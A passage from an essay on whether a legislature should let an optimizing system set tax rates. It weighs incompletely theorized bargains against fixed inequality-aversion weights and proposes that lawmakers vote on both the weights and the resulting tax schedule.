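Yet legislators often reach agreement without settling such questions. Cleo might accept a top rate of 43 percent in return for higher child benefits, and Ben might accept the benefits to keep the top rate down. Each gets what they care about most, and neither has to adopt the other's view of fairness. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such agreements "incompletely theorized". A machine needs a complete objective, so Ben and Cleo would have to settle on one weight for top earners, and whoever lost that vote might get nothing in return. But legislative bargains can be unfair too, because people without a strong party or lobby may be left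 to pay for them.

A schedule is also easier to judge than a formula. A nurse who earns $45,000 can read a tax table and see what she would owe, but she can't tell what she would owe under an inequality aversion of 0.8 until someone has run the program. If a law fixed the weights and let the system update the rates every year, taxes could change a great deal without a vote. In the earlier example, closing loopholes raised the best top rate from 42.5 to 55 percent, even though the weight stayed at 0.72.

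A legislature could instead vote on the weights the system uses to draft a tax schedule, then debate and vote on that schedule like any other bill. Members could reject a result they disliked, even if it followed from weights they had supported. Amending the schedule would be harder, because changing one rate affects revenue and the best values of the other rates. Legislators who wanted control over the bill would need their own staff to rerun the system for each amendment.
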